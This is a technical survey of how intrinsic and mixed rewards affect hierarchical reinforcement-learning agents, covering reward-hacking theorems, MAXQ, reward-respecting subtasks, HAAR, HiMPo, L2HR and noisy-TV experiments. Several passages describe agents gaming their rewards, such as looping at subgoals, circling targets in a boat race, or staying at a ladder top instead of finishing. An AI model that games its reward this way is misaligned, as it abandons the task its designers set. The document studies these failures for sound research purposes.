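The safe condition guarantees only that the best policy stays the best, so the mixed reward can still rank the other policies differently from the extrinsic reward. Suppose the earlier example, with a constant bonus of 0.5, λ = 0.5 and a discount of 0.95, has a third option, "leave", which gives an extrinsic reward of 4 and ends the episode. Finishing still has the highest mixed return, at 10. But wandering forever has a mixed return of 5, which is higher than the 4 for leaving, even though wandering has an extrinsic return of 0.

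The difference between the two rewards can matter a good deal in a hierarchical agent, because the meta-controller depends on a controller that may not yet know how to finish. Until the controller learns, the meta-controller is effectively choosing between leaving and wandering, and the mixed reward favours the option that is worse under the designer's extrinsic objective.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, over all policies, including stochastic ones, every pair is hackable unless both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

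Adding a bonus therefore almost always reverses the order of some pair of policies, however small λ is. The exceptions occur when $J_I$ is a straight-line function of $J_E$, as it was when the meta-controller could only finish or wander. *Correlated Proxies* calls the standard of allowing no reversals too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also say it is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. A reversed pair does no harm if the agent never has to choose between those two policies.

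The result is more favourable when there are finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, every reward function has a different, non-trivial one that never reverses the order of two policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line.) A meta-controller has finitely many policies if it chooses deterministically from a fixed list of subgoals in a finite set of states. If $\lambda R_I$ is smaller than the smallest non-zero extrinsic gap between any two of these policies, the mixture never reverses their order. But the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the smallest gap is likely to be tiny and the condition hard to meet.

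### Treating means as ends

In the examples so far, the bonus drew the agent away from the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a bonus for something the agent has to do anyway, such as reaching a useful subgoal, can lead to the worst possible policy.

Their example concerns a flat agent that maximises its average reward per step, with no discounting. It has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

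- In the **common state** the reward is 0. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the **instrumental goal** the reward is −1. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the terminal goal, and choosing "stay" keeps it where it is.
- At the **terminal goal** the reward is a large number $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

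The best policy is always to move. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues calculate its average reward as

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the values in their diagrams, this average is about 1.12. Out of every 17 steps, the agent spends 15 waiting in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average of −1.

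If the agent also receives an intrinsic reward of $x$ for each step at the instrumental goal, staying there gives an average of $x - 1$, while always moving gives $(x+19)/17$. Staying gives the higher average once $x$ exceeds 2.25. An intrinsic reward of little more than a tenth of the prize, for a state that every successful agent must pass through, therefore reduces the average extrinsic reward from 1.12 to −1, which is worse than never leaving the common state. If the common state is harder to leave, with $\epsilon = 1/100$, an intrinsic reward of about 1.2 is enough to make staying the better policy under the mixed reward.

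Marklund and colleagues express the problem in terms of value. The value of a state, $V_*(s)$, is how much more reward than average the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the best policy. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the prize is one step away. Taking the common state as zero, the rewards of the common state, the instrumental goal and the prize are 0, −1 and 20, and their values are roughly 0, 16.8 and 18.9.

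They say that a training reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, for some $c > 0$ and some constant $k$,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The constants allow for rescaling and shifting the reward, which don't change the best policy. The degree of conflation is $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the agent trains on value alone, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it trains on the true reward. In the example with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the formulas imply that the agent stays at the instrumental goal once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13.

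Their main theorem gives a sense in which slight conflation can lead to severe misalignment. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, there are values of $M$ large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough that every policy maximising $\hat r$ has a true average of −1.

The proof fixes the degree of conflation first and then chooses the environment, with $\epsilon$ below $\beta/3$ and $M$ above $9/\beta^2$. For $\beta = 0.1$, that means a prize above 900 and a chance of less than 1 in 30 of leaving the common state at each step. For $\beta = 0.01$, the prize must be above 90,000 and the chance less than 1 in 300. These values are sufficient but not always necessary, as the figure of 0.13 shows. The order of the steps matters because in any one finite environment, a small enough degree of conflation does no harm, for the same reason as a small enough λ.

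Complete conflation is much more dangerous. At $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, any prize above about 1.08 leads to the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce complete conflation. People often choose a situation for what they expect to follow from it, but the method treats the choice as evidence that the situation is rewarding in itself.

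They trace the failure to two properties of the environment:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They proved the theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too narrow for real tasks. For more realistic evidence, they point to earlier experiments with flat agents. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people, and the agent stayed at the top of a ladder because the learned reward was high there. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled the same few targets without finishing the lap. An agent that was rewarded for steering a bicycle towards a goal rode around it indefinitely. In each case, the agent kept collecting reward for progress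 without completing the task. These cases show that the failure happens, but not how often or at what degree of conflation.

### What this implies for a meta-controller

Marklund and colleagues did not study hierarchical agents, so the following is an inference. Suppose a meta-controller receives an intrinsic reward each time the controller reaches a subgoal. Designers choose subgoals because they lead to extrinsic reward, so subgoals tend to have high value but little extrinsic reward of their own. This holds whenever completing the task ends the episode or sends the agent back to a distant start. The controller also trains to reach subgoals reliably, so the agent can revisit them more easily as the controller improves.

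A discounted version of the problem shows how small the payment has to be. Let the meta-controller receive $p$ for each subgoal reached, with λ already included, and let the task reward of 10 come after $m$ subgoals and end the episode. Going for the task reward gives

$$p\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma} + 10\,\gamma^m,$$

and returning to an easy subgoal forever gives $p/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the loop wins once $p > 10(1-\gamma)$. The distance $m$ drops out, because the agent collects the same payments on the way to the task reward as it would in the loop. With a discount of 0.95 per decision, the payment must stay below 5% of the final reward, and with a discount of 0.99 it must stay below 1%.

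Rewarding each subgoal only once per episode would prevent the loop. With ten subgoals at 0.2 each, no policy could collect more than 2 in subgoal rewards, so the designer could lose at most 2 in extrinsic reward. The agent might still take detours to collect the subgoal rewards.

Few of the designs described so far run this risk at the top level. In h-DQN and the feature-control agent, the meta-controller receives only extrinsic reward, so it gains nothing by returning to the same subgoal. The sub-managers in *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* are more at risk because their reward is mixed. Potential-based shaping, which rewards increases in value and penalises decreases, would remove the incentive to loop.

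### A task where no bonus changes the best policy

Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the opposite case. In their task TinyReproduce, a flat agent with a memory sees ten symbols one at a time and must then reproduce them in reverse order. The episode ends at the first mistake or when the sequence is complete. In the "dense" version the agent receives a tenth of a point after each correct symbol, and in the "sparse" version it receives the same total at the end.

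They prove that for any bonus that is a non-negative function of what the agent has observed so far, the policies that maximise the mixed reward are exactly those that maximise the extrinsic reward, however large the designer makes λ.

The proof depends on two features of the task. First, the agent cannot influence what it sees at any given moment, because the symbols appear on a fixed schedule and the screen shows a constant image while the agent answers. Second, its answers affect only how long the episode lasts, and each correct answer makes it longer. A longer episode contains every observation in a shorter one plus more observations, each with a bonus of zero or more. An agent that answers more symbols correctly therefore collects at least as much bonus.

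Here the policy with the highest $J_E$ also has the highest $J_I$, so the bracket $J_I(\pi^*_\lambda) - J_I(\pi^*_E)$ in the limit on the loss cannot be positive, and the loss is zero for every λ. The same is true in any task where an extrinsically best policy also maximises the bonus, and in such a task the designer doesn't need to keep λ small.

The sparse version also requires a high enough discount factor. Because the reward comes only at the end, an agent that discounts future reward heavily might make a deliberate mistake to receive a partial reward sooner. After eight correct answers, for example, a mistake gives 0.8 immediately, while two more correct answers give 1 one step later. For ten symbols, the proof rules this out by assuming a discount factor above 0.9, a condition the experiments met.

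Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two bonuses, E3B and NovelD, on six network designs, with ten runs for each combination. Neither bonus changed the average success rate by more than 0.08. This agrees with the proposition but supports it less than the number of runs suggests. Three of the six designs almost never succeeded with or without a bonus, so a bonus could hardly have made them worse. NovelD rewards only observations that are new in the episode, and it gave essentially no bonus in this task. The informative comparisons are therefore between E3B and no bonus in the three designs that could learn. The two strongest, GRU and LSTM, succeeded about 90% of the time with or without E3B.

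The guarantee does not extend to tasks where the agent chooses what to see. In MysteryPath, raising the weight on E3B from 0.03 to 0.1 cut the success rate after 5 million steps from about 0.22 to zero for two designs. Each design had only one run at the higher weight, and the result does not show whether the best policy changed or the agent failed to learn it.

A meta-controller will rarely satisfy the conditions of the proposition, because it decides where the agent goes and therefore what the agent sees. The effect of a bonus at every decision still depends on whether success prolongs the episode or ends it. If a mistake ends the episode, the bonus gives the meta-controller another reason to avoid mistakes, although it may still influence which safe route the agent takes. If completing the task ends the episode, as in finish-or-wander, the bonus gives the meta-controller a reason to delay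 completion.

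## Can the agent go wrong when only the lower level has an intrinsic reward?

Yes, because the meta-controller can only choose among behaviours that the controller has learned. In h-DQN, for example, the meta-controller ranks subgoals by extrinsic reward alone, but the controller trains on intrinsic reward for reaching them. If the controller always takes a short route through a hazard, the meta-controller may predict the damage accurately but have no better route to choose. The limit on the loss in the previous section does not cover this loss, because it only compares policies that share the same controller.

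### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; first published in a journal in 2000). In MAXQ, the designer splits a task into subtasks, which can use single actions or call smaller subtasks. For example, a taxi's task consists of picking up a passenger and delivering them, and both subtasks call another that drives to a given place. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends and a pseudo-reward, an intrinsic reward that depends on the state where the subtask ends. Its total reward also includes the original reward received while it runs.

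Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the finished agent:

- A **hierarchically optimal** policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- In a **recursively optimal** policy, each subtask does as well as it can by its own reward, given how the subtasks it calls behave.

A recursively optimal policy can be worse than a hierarchically optimal one. His example is a small maze in which a robot starts in the left-hand room and must reach a goal in the right-hand room, with a reward of −1 for each move. Two doors connect the rooms. The designer defines one subtask, Exit, that ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and another, GotoGoal, that ends at the goal. Both exits have a pseudo-reward of 0. The goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one.

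Suppose the robot stands two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one.

| Exit | Moves to the exit | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Exit minimizes only the moves inside its own room, so it takes the lower door. GotoGoal then takes the shortest path to the goal. Each subtask is solved optimally, but the full route is two moves longer than necessary. The top level's objective is to minimize the total number of moves, but it can't prevent this because it can only call Exit, not choose the door.

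The loss is limited for the same reason as in the previous section. Exit takes the wrong door only if that door saves moves inside the room, so the agent loses at most the difference in value between the two exits, which is 4.

The designer can repair the example by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the true values of the two exits. The upper door then totals −4 − 2 = −6 and the other door −2 − 6 = −8, so Exit takes the upper door. But to set these values, the designer must know what will happen after the subtask ends. Dietterich reports that Dean and Lin (1995) showed how an algorithm can start with guesses for these values, solve the subtasks, correct the guesses and repeat until it reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. Because the algorithm solves the subtasks repeatedly, it isn't always faster than learning the original task without a hierarchy.

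An easier repair is to define several versions of a subtask and let the level above choose between them. With one subtask for each door, the top level could pick the one for the upper door. Dietterich notes that the problem does not arise when every subtask has a single end state, which is why earlier researchers had not noticed it.

Carelessly chosen end conditions can waste far more than two moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the right-hand room's subtask end when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back out. The top level then has to call Exit again, and the robot goes back and forth forever, with a reward of −1 per move. Dietterich found mistakes like this easy to make.

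He accepted recursive optimality because it lets the agent solve each subtask without knowing where it will be used. The taxi can learn once how to drive to a place and use the same skill whether or not it has a passenger. A solution that depended on what came next would be harder to reuse.

### Correct values, wrong behaviour

MAXQ also keeps the pseudo-rewards out of the upper level's calculations. Its learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, learns two estimates of the reward still to come before a subtask ends. The agent uses the first, which includes the pseudo-reward, only to choose actions within the subtask. The level above uses the second, which leaves the pseudo-reward out, to calculate the subtask's value. Dietterich warns that using a single estimate for both purposes would let the pseudo-rewards "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy.

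He proves that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In the maze, the top level would therefore learn that reaching the goal from the robot's square takes eight moves. That is correct given the lower level's behaviour, but a better behaviour would take six. Keeping the rewards separate prevents the upper level from pursuing the wrong quantity, but it doesn't improve the lower level's skills.

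### When the shortest path is the wrong path

A subtask in MAXQ still counts the original reward on the way to its end state. The controller in h-DQN receives only the critic's intrinsic reward, so it can ignore penalties in the original reward along the way. This is why giving each subtask a single end state solves the problem in MAXQ but not in h-DQN.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives +1 for reaching a goal in the other, which ends the episode. A grey region lies between the start and the hallway, and every step that ends in it gives a reward of −1. All other steps give 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route goes around the grey region, takes 18 steps and has a return of $0.99^{17}$, or about 0.843.

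The hallway is a natural subgoal because every successful route passes through it. A shortest-path option is trained with a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the hallway, regardless of the environment's rewards, so it goes straight through the grey region.

Suppose an upper level can only use this option and another that leads from the hallway to the goal. If the shortest path crosses two or more grey cells, they reduce the return by at least 1.79 after discounting, while the goal adds less than 1, so the total is negative. If the upper level could stay in the first room, it would do better to stay there, for a return of 0. That would be the right decision given its options, but the return would still be 0.843 lower than the best policy's. More training at the upper level would not help, because no combination of its options reaches the goal without crossing the grey region.

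The actual experiment was kinder, because the planner also had the four single actions. Planning updates the value of a state by

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_o \Big[ r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,o)\,V(s') \Big]$$

where $r(s,o)$ is the expected discounted reward while option $o$ runs, and $p(s'\mid s,o)$ is the chance of ending in $s'$, discounted for the time taken. Since the maximum includes single actions, the planner can ignore a bad option, and Sutton and colleagues report that planning eventually found the optimal policy in every case. The bad option still had a cost. Planning with it was slower than planning with no option at all, partly because the planner had five choices to evaluate in each state instead of four.

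A fixed set of options can exclude the best policy, as the doorway options did in the first section. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less experience. In the agents with separate levels described earlier, such as h-DQN and Director, the meta-controller picks goals and cannot choose single actions. Any penalty that the lower-level controller ignores therefore remains in the final policy, unless a different choice of goals happens to avoid it. This may be one reason Director scored better when its worker also received extrinsic reward.

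### Keeping the original reward inside the subtask

The remedy that Sutton and colleagues propose is a reward-respecting subtask. The option collects the original reward at every step and receives a bonus only when it stops. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} \gamma^{j-1} R_j + \gamma^{K-1} z(S_K)\Big]$$

where $R_j$ is the original reward, $K$ is the step at which the option stops, and $z(S_K)$ is the stopping value of the state it stops in. A shortest-path option replaces $R_j$ with −1.

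The stopping value starts from the agent's own estimate of what each state is worth. This estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, $\hat v(s) = \sum_j w_j x_j(s)$. For an option meant to reach states where feature $i$ is high, the stopping value is

$$z^i(s) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) - w_i x_i(s) + \bar w^i x_i(s).$$

This is the ordinary estimate $\hat v(s)$ with the weight of feature $i$ replaced by a bonus weight $\bar w^i$. The bonus for stopping is therefore $(\bar w^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$, which is zero in any state that lacks the feature. The option stops as soon as the stopping value is at least the estimated value of continuing.

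The designer or the agent sets $\bar w^i$ to one of the highest values that $w_i$ takes over time, so that the agent has a skill ready for when the feature matters. For example, a key might be worthless now but valuable once there is a locked door. Without a bonus, the stopping value would equal the estimated value of the state, and the option would be another attempt at the main task.

In the two-room grid, the feature is 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere, and the bonus weight is 1. The other values were still 0 when the agent learned the option. The option goes around the grey region and reaches the hallway in 12 steps, so its value is $0.99^{11}$, or about 0.895. Planning with this option was much faster than planning with the shortest-path option or with single actions alone.

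This resembles Dietterich's fix for the maze, where the pseudo-reward for each exit equals the exit's true value. But here most of the pseudo-reward comes from the agent's own value estimates. If those are wrong, the option can end in the wrong place, though it still avoids penalties on the way.

### How large should the stopping bonus be?

Sutton and colleagues tried bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 100, the option went back to taking the shortest path through the grey region, even though its reward still included every penalty. This happened because discounting makes the stopping value about 1% higher when the option arrives one step earlier. That gain is about 0.01 when the stopping value is 1, far less than the penalty for a grey cell, but it grows to about 1 when the stopping value is 100, which roughly equals the penalty. A large enough bonus makes the original reward too small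 to matter, just as a large λ does in a mixed reward.

At 10, the route was between the two, and planning was still faster than with the shortest-path option. At 0.1, planning was fastest at first because the option was close to the best policy for the whole task, but it fell behind later.

Even with a bonus weight of 1, the option takes the agent back to the hallway instead of to the goal from states in the second room near the hallway, because stopping in the hallway is worth as much as reaching the goal and takes fewer steps. A planner that can also choose single actions would not use the option in those states, but a meta-controller that can't choose single actions would have to choose carefully when to call it.

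Sutton and colleagues then compared four kinds of option in a larger grid of four rooms, where each move goes in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. They again included single actions with each kind. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and eigenoptions, and slowest with options from a method called option-critic. (Eigenoptions train on intrinsic rewards that the agent derives from the layout of the environment.) Planning with single actions alone was slow at first but ended slightly ahead of all four.

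That final lead may mean little, because the comparison uses the planner's estimate of the start state's value, and several estimates ended up higher than any policy could achieve. Option-critic trains its options on the task reward alone, but its poor result isn't clear evidence against extrinsic reward, because its options reliably reached the goal from the start state. They were poor in states the agent rarely visited while learning, and the planner sampled states from the whole grid. Option-critic also rarely learned four distinct options, because it had no stopping bonuses to make them different.

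### Rewarding the lower level for the upper level's progress

Reward-respecting subtasks give the lower level the original reward plus a bonus. Another approach derives the lower level's whole reward from the upper level's estimates of extrinsic return. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, introduced an agent of this kind called HAAR. Its upper level picks a skill every $k$ steps and trains on the extrinsic reward collected during those steps, $r^h_t$. At each of the $k$ steps, the lower level receives

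$$r^l = \frac{1}{k}\Big[\, r^h_t + \gamma_h V_h(s_{t+k}) - V_h(s_t) \Big]$$

where $V_h$ is the upper level's value function and $\gamma_h$ its discount factor. The bracket is a one-sample estimate of the upper level's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the upper level expected.

In Dietterich's maze, this reward would contain the exit values that the designer otherwise has to guess. If the robot currently leaves by the lower door, its square has a value of −8. Leaving by the lower door again gives an advantage of −2 − 6 + 8 = 0, and leaving by the upper door gives −4 − 2 + 8 = 2. The lower level earns more for choosing the better door, by exactly the number of moves saved. (HAAR's skills last a fixed number of steps, so the maze only illustrates the principle.)

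#### What Li and colleagues prove

They argue that improving the lower level on this reward also improves the extrinsic return of the whole agent. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for that return, with one discount per upper-level decision. Now let a new policy $\tilde\pi$ act while the old policy's value function measures the advantages. Each advantage adds the value of the next state and subtracts the value of the present one. Along a whole episode these terms cancel, leaving

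$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma_h^{\,n}\, A_h^{(n)}\Big]$$

where $A_h^{(n)}$ is the advantage at the upper level's $n$-th decision. The sum is the improvement over the old policy. The lower level trains on the same advantages, so its expected return is approximately a positive constant times the same sum, and raising one raises the other.

The argument requires that the learning algorithm reliably improve each level as measured by that level's own reward, that one level stay fixed while the other changes, and that both discount factors be close to 1, with $k$ not too large. Li and colleagues break the second condition in practice by updating both levels on the same data. In one maze, updating both levels together reached the same final success rate as strict alternation and learned about twice as fast.

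The third condition matters because the lower level discounts at every step, while the upper level discounts only once per decision. Li and colleagues set both discount factors to 0.99 and ended training with $k = 10$ for a four-legged "ant" robot and $k = 500$ for a "swimmer". With $k = 10$, the upper level gives the next decision a weight of 0.99 and the lower level gives it $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. With $k = 500$, the lower level's weight is $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 0.01. The lower level then gives almost no weight to anything after the current skill, so the approximation in the proof fails badly.

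The swimmer still learned its task, probably because each advantage already includes the estimated value of what comes next, so even a short-sighted lower level is rewarded for ending in a good state. If the new skills have an expected advantage of at least zero from every state, then by the formula for $\eta(\tilde\pi)$ the whole agent does no worse. Setting the lower level's discount factor to $\gamma_h^{1/k}$, which is about 0.999 for $k = 10$, also removes the mismatch, because the two sums are then equal up to a constant.

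In practice, a more serious condition is that the upper level's values must be roughly right, because an untrained upper level gives the lower level meaningless rewards. Li and colleagues therefore start with skills the agent has already learned by another method, SNN4HRL, so that it reaches some extrinsic reward early.

#### How well HAAR works

The tests of HAAR covered two mazes and a food-gathering task, with five runs each. The robots had no access to their coordinates. In the swimmer's maze, HAAR reached almost 100% success in fewer than 200 rounds of training. A flat agent almost never succeeded in either maze. Two methods that set subgoals as positions did no better than the flat agent, because without coordinates they could not measure the distance to a subgoal.

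The most relevant comparison is with SNN4HRL, which used the same initial skills but kept them fixed. HAAR learned faster and reached better final performance in all three tasks. Since both upper levels train on extrinsic reward, this is direct evidence that fixed skills can hold back an upper level even when it has the right objective. It doesn't show that HAAR's advantage-based reward is better for adapting skills than plain extrinsic reward.

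### More than two levels, and more than one agent

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025) provide that comparison in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HiMPo, extends the idea to teams of workers, the agents that act in the environment, under a manager and optional sub-managers. The manager trains on the average environment reward of the workers under each sub-manager. A worker's reward is the advantage of the level above it, divided by the number of steps its goal lasts.

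Sub-managers receive a mixture. For a goal that lasts $\alpha$ steps, a sub-manager gets

$$\frac{A_{\text{manager}}}{K} + \sum_{j=0}^{\alpha-1} \bar r_{t+j}$$

where $K$ is the number of decisions that the sub-manager makes for each goal from the manager, and $\bar r$ is the environment reward of the worker that received the goal. The second part tells the sub-manager which of its goals worked, since the manager's advantage is the same for all of them.

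This mixed reward is much safer than adding a novelty bonus. The manager's advantages add up to the improvement in extrinsic return over the old policy, so in the idealised case the two parts of the sub-manager's return increase and decrease together. This is therefore one of the exceptions from the previous section, where mixing does not change how policies rank.

Marzi and colleagues prove a version of this for each level. A manager, sub-manager or worker that maximises its own reward also maximises the workers' extrinsic return if the other levels stay fixed. In practice, as in HAAR, the levels learn at the same time. For the two lower levels, the proof also assumes discount factors close to 1 and goals that do not last too long. It assumes that all workers are interchangeable, with the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards.

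Marzi and colleagues' most informative test is a foraging game with ten agents. An agent earns reward by eating resources, but delivering resources to a fixed place lengthens the episode, which can raise the return. They changed what the workers trained on and kept the manager's reward the same. The table gives average returns over eight runs.

| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
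| Manager's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Advantage + environment reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Environment reward | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the hard version, workers did about three times as well without direct access to the environment reward. This seems to contradict FeUdal Networks and the feature-control agent, where giving the lower level some extrinsic reward helped. The foraging game probably differs because its extrinsic reward favours eating now, while the benefit of delivering comes much later. Workers that see the immediate reward learn to eat. The manager's value function can include that later benefit, so the manager's advantage gives credit for deliveries.

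The advantage made little difference in a second task, where robots explore a grid together. With seven robots, the average returns were 121, 117 and 117 for the same three rewards. Removing the sub-managers' local environment reward mattered far more, cutting the return to 67. So an advantage can replace extrinsic reward at the lowest level, but only if the manager's values are accurate and there is some way to tell one subordinate's contribution from another's.

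### Writing a separate reward for each level

All these remedies assume that the extrinsic reward already includes everything the designer cares about. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, consider designers who also care how the agent does the task. A rescue robot, for instance, might have to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. The first requirement concerns which subtask to choose and the second concerns how to carry it out, so Qian and colleagues add a separate reward at each level:

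$$\text{upper level: } r_{\text{opt}} + \tilde r_H \qquad\qquad \text{lower level: } r_p + \tilde r_L$$

For the upper level, $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the task reward collected during the current option, and $\tilde r_H$ is a designed reward that can depend on the previous option. For the lower level, $r_p$ is the usual pseudo-reward for progress towards the subgoal, and $\tilde r_L$ is a designed reward that can depend on the current option.

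Qian and colleagues prove that this form can express requirements that a single reward $\tilde r(s,a)$ cannot. If the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last, a reward based only on the state and action cannot penalise switching types too early. A designer could also add the missing information to the state, but the hierarchy is convenient because the previous and current options already contain it.

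Their method, L2HR, has a language model write the two designed rewards as code from a description in plain English. In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each setting. Qian and colleagues compared these with "flat" candidates, where the model wrote a single reward for both levels, and with agents that had no designed reward. All three kinds of agent were hierarchical.

The experiments used three simulated settings. Rescue World has the two requirements described above. In iTHOR, a household simulator, the agent must alternate between apples and eggs and keep away from a stool when handling eggs. In Kitchen, the agent must chop ingredients in a given order, and its low-level behaviour is fixed. The table shows how often the trained policies achieved the highest possible score on each requirement.

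| Requirement | No designed reward | One flat reward | A reward for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, order of deliveries | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Rescue World, avoiding hazards | 0% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| iTHOR, alternating objects | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| iTHOR, avoiding the stool | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Kitchen, chopping order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

The figures for designed rewards include only candidates whose agents completed the task, and the samples are small. In Kitchen, the percentages correspond to 1 of 10 flat candidates and 13 of 14 hierarchical ones.

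The column for agents with no designed reward shows the same failure as the shortest-path option. A lower level trained only on progress towards its subgoal walks through hazards and past the stool because its reward doesn't penalize either. Adding a penalty to the lower level's reward usually fixes this, if the reward function receives the right information. In iTHOR, however, the flat rewards lowered the agent's average score for avoiding the stool to −35.2, from −23.4 with no designed reward. The flat code applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, because it had no information about when the agent was on its way to do so.

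In Kitchen, access to the options made a reward for the chopping order easier to write, though a flat reward could also describe that order in principle. The flat reward's code would have to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping. With the options, the language model could refer to "chop onion" directly.

Thirty people also watched videos of the agents in Rescue World and Kitchen and rated how well they followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. For delivery order, agents with a reward for each level averaged 4.76 and agents with a flat reward averaged 2.42. For chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two kinds of agent received similar ratings for avoiding hazards, as expected, since a flat reward can express that requirement fairly easily.

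L2HR brings a mixed total back to the upper level. Unlike a novelty bonus, the designed reward $\tilde r_H$ expresses the designer's wishes, but if the language model makes it too large, the policy that maximizes the total may abandon the task to collect it. Qian and colleagues tell the model the approximate size of the task reward so that it can choose a suitable scale. They also discard any trained agent whose task reward falls below a threshold, which removes agents that fail at the task but keeps those that lose some task reward and stay above the threshold.

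## What have experiments found when the two rewards are summed?

Adding an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one can go wrong in two ways. One is distraction, where the agent collects the bonus instead of doing the task, as in finish-or-wander. The other is a combination effect, where training on the sum produces behaviour that neither reward produces alone. Lowering the mixing weight λ is the natural remedy for distraction, but it may not help with a combination effect, because the agent can show one and still earn a high extrinsic reward. Most of the evidence comes from flat (non-hierarchical) agents.

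### The noisy television

The standard example of distraction is a television that shows random images. An agent that earns a bonus for whatever it fails to predict can keep earning it forever by watching the television, as with the coloured display in the alarm example. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as an intrinsic reward in 1991, and the problem with random environments soon emerged.

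Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent had to reach the room farthest from its start, and received an extrinsic reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. It also received a bonus. One neural network summarised each image as a list of features, another predicted the features of the next image, and the bonus was the squared error of that prediction.

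Without the bonus, the agent never found the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With the bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The experiment used two kinds of features, one from a fixed random network and the other from a network trained to identify which action the agent had just taken. The trained features should leave out noise that the agent can't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind. They didn't protect against the noise here because the agent controlled the channel.

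Some agents recovered, so in at least some cases the television delayed learning without permanently replacing the task. The experiment does not show whether watching television was ever the best policy under the summed reward. If reaching the goal ends the episode and the discount factor is 0.99, watching forever is worth more than an immediate goal reward of 1 when the weighted bonus exceeds 0.01 per step. Below that threshold, an agent that keeps watching has not finished learning.

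Burda and colleagues did not see curious agents drawn to noise in ordinary video games, but in *Pong*, agents trained on curiosity alone pursued longer and longer rallies while their scores levelled off.

They also tried the sum on five Atari games with sparse rewards, using λ = 0.01. The average score rose in four of them, for example from 1,783 to 2,505 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and fell from 5,020 to 3,037 in *Private Eye*. Each average comes from only three runs, and they did not tune λ. In *Venture*, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, so only one of the three runs scored at all.

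### The same bonuses on sixty games

By 2019 many papers had reported high scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* with new exploration bonuses. But they used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so it was hard to tell how much the bonuses had contributed. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses on the same flat agent, Rainbow (an improved DQN), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They trained it for 200 million frames and averaged the results over five runs. The comparison agent had no bonus and explored by occasionally taking a random action.

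In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent without a bonus scored poorly, while agents with one consistently reached 2,500 points and sometimes scored much higher. The bonuses did not improve performance on five of six other games known for difficult exploration, and they typically made it worse on easier games.

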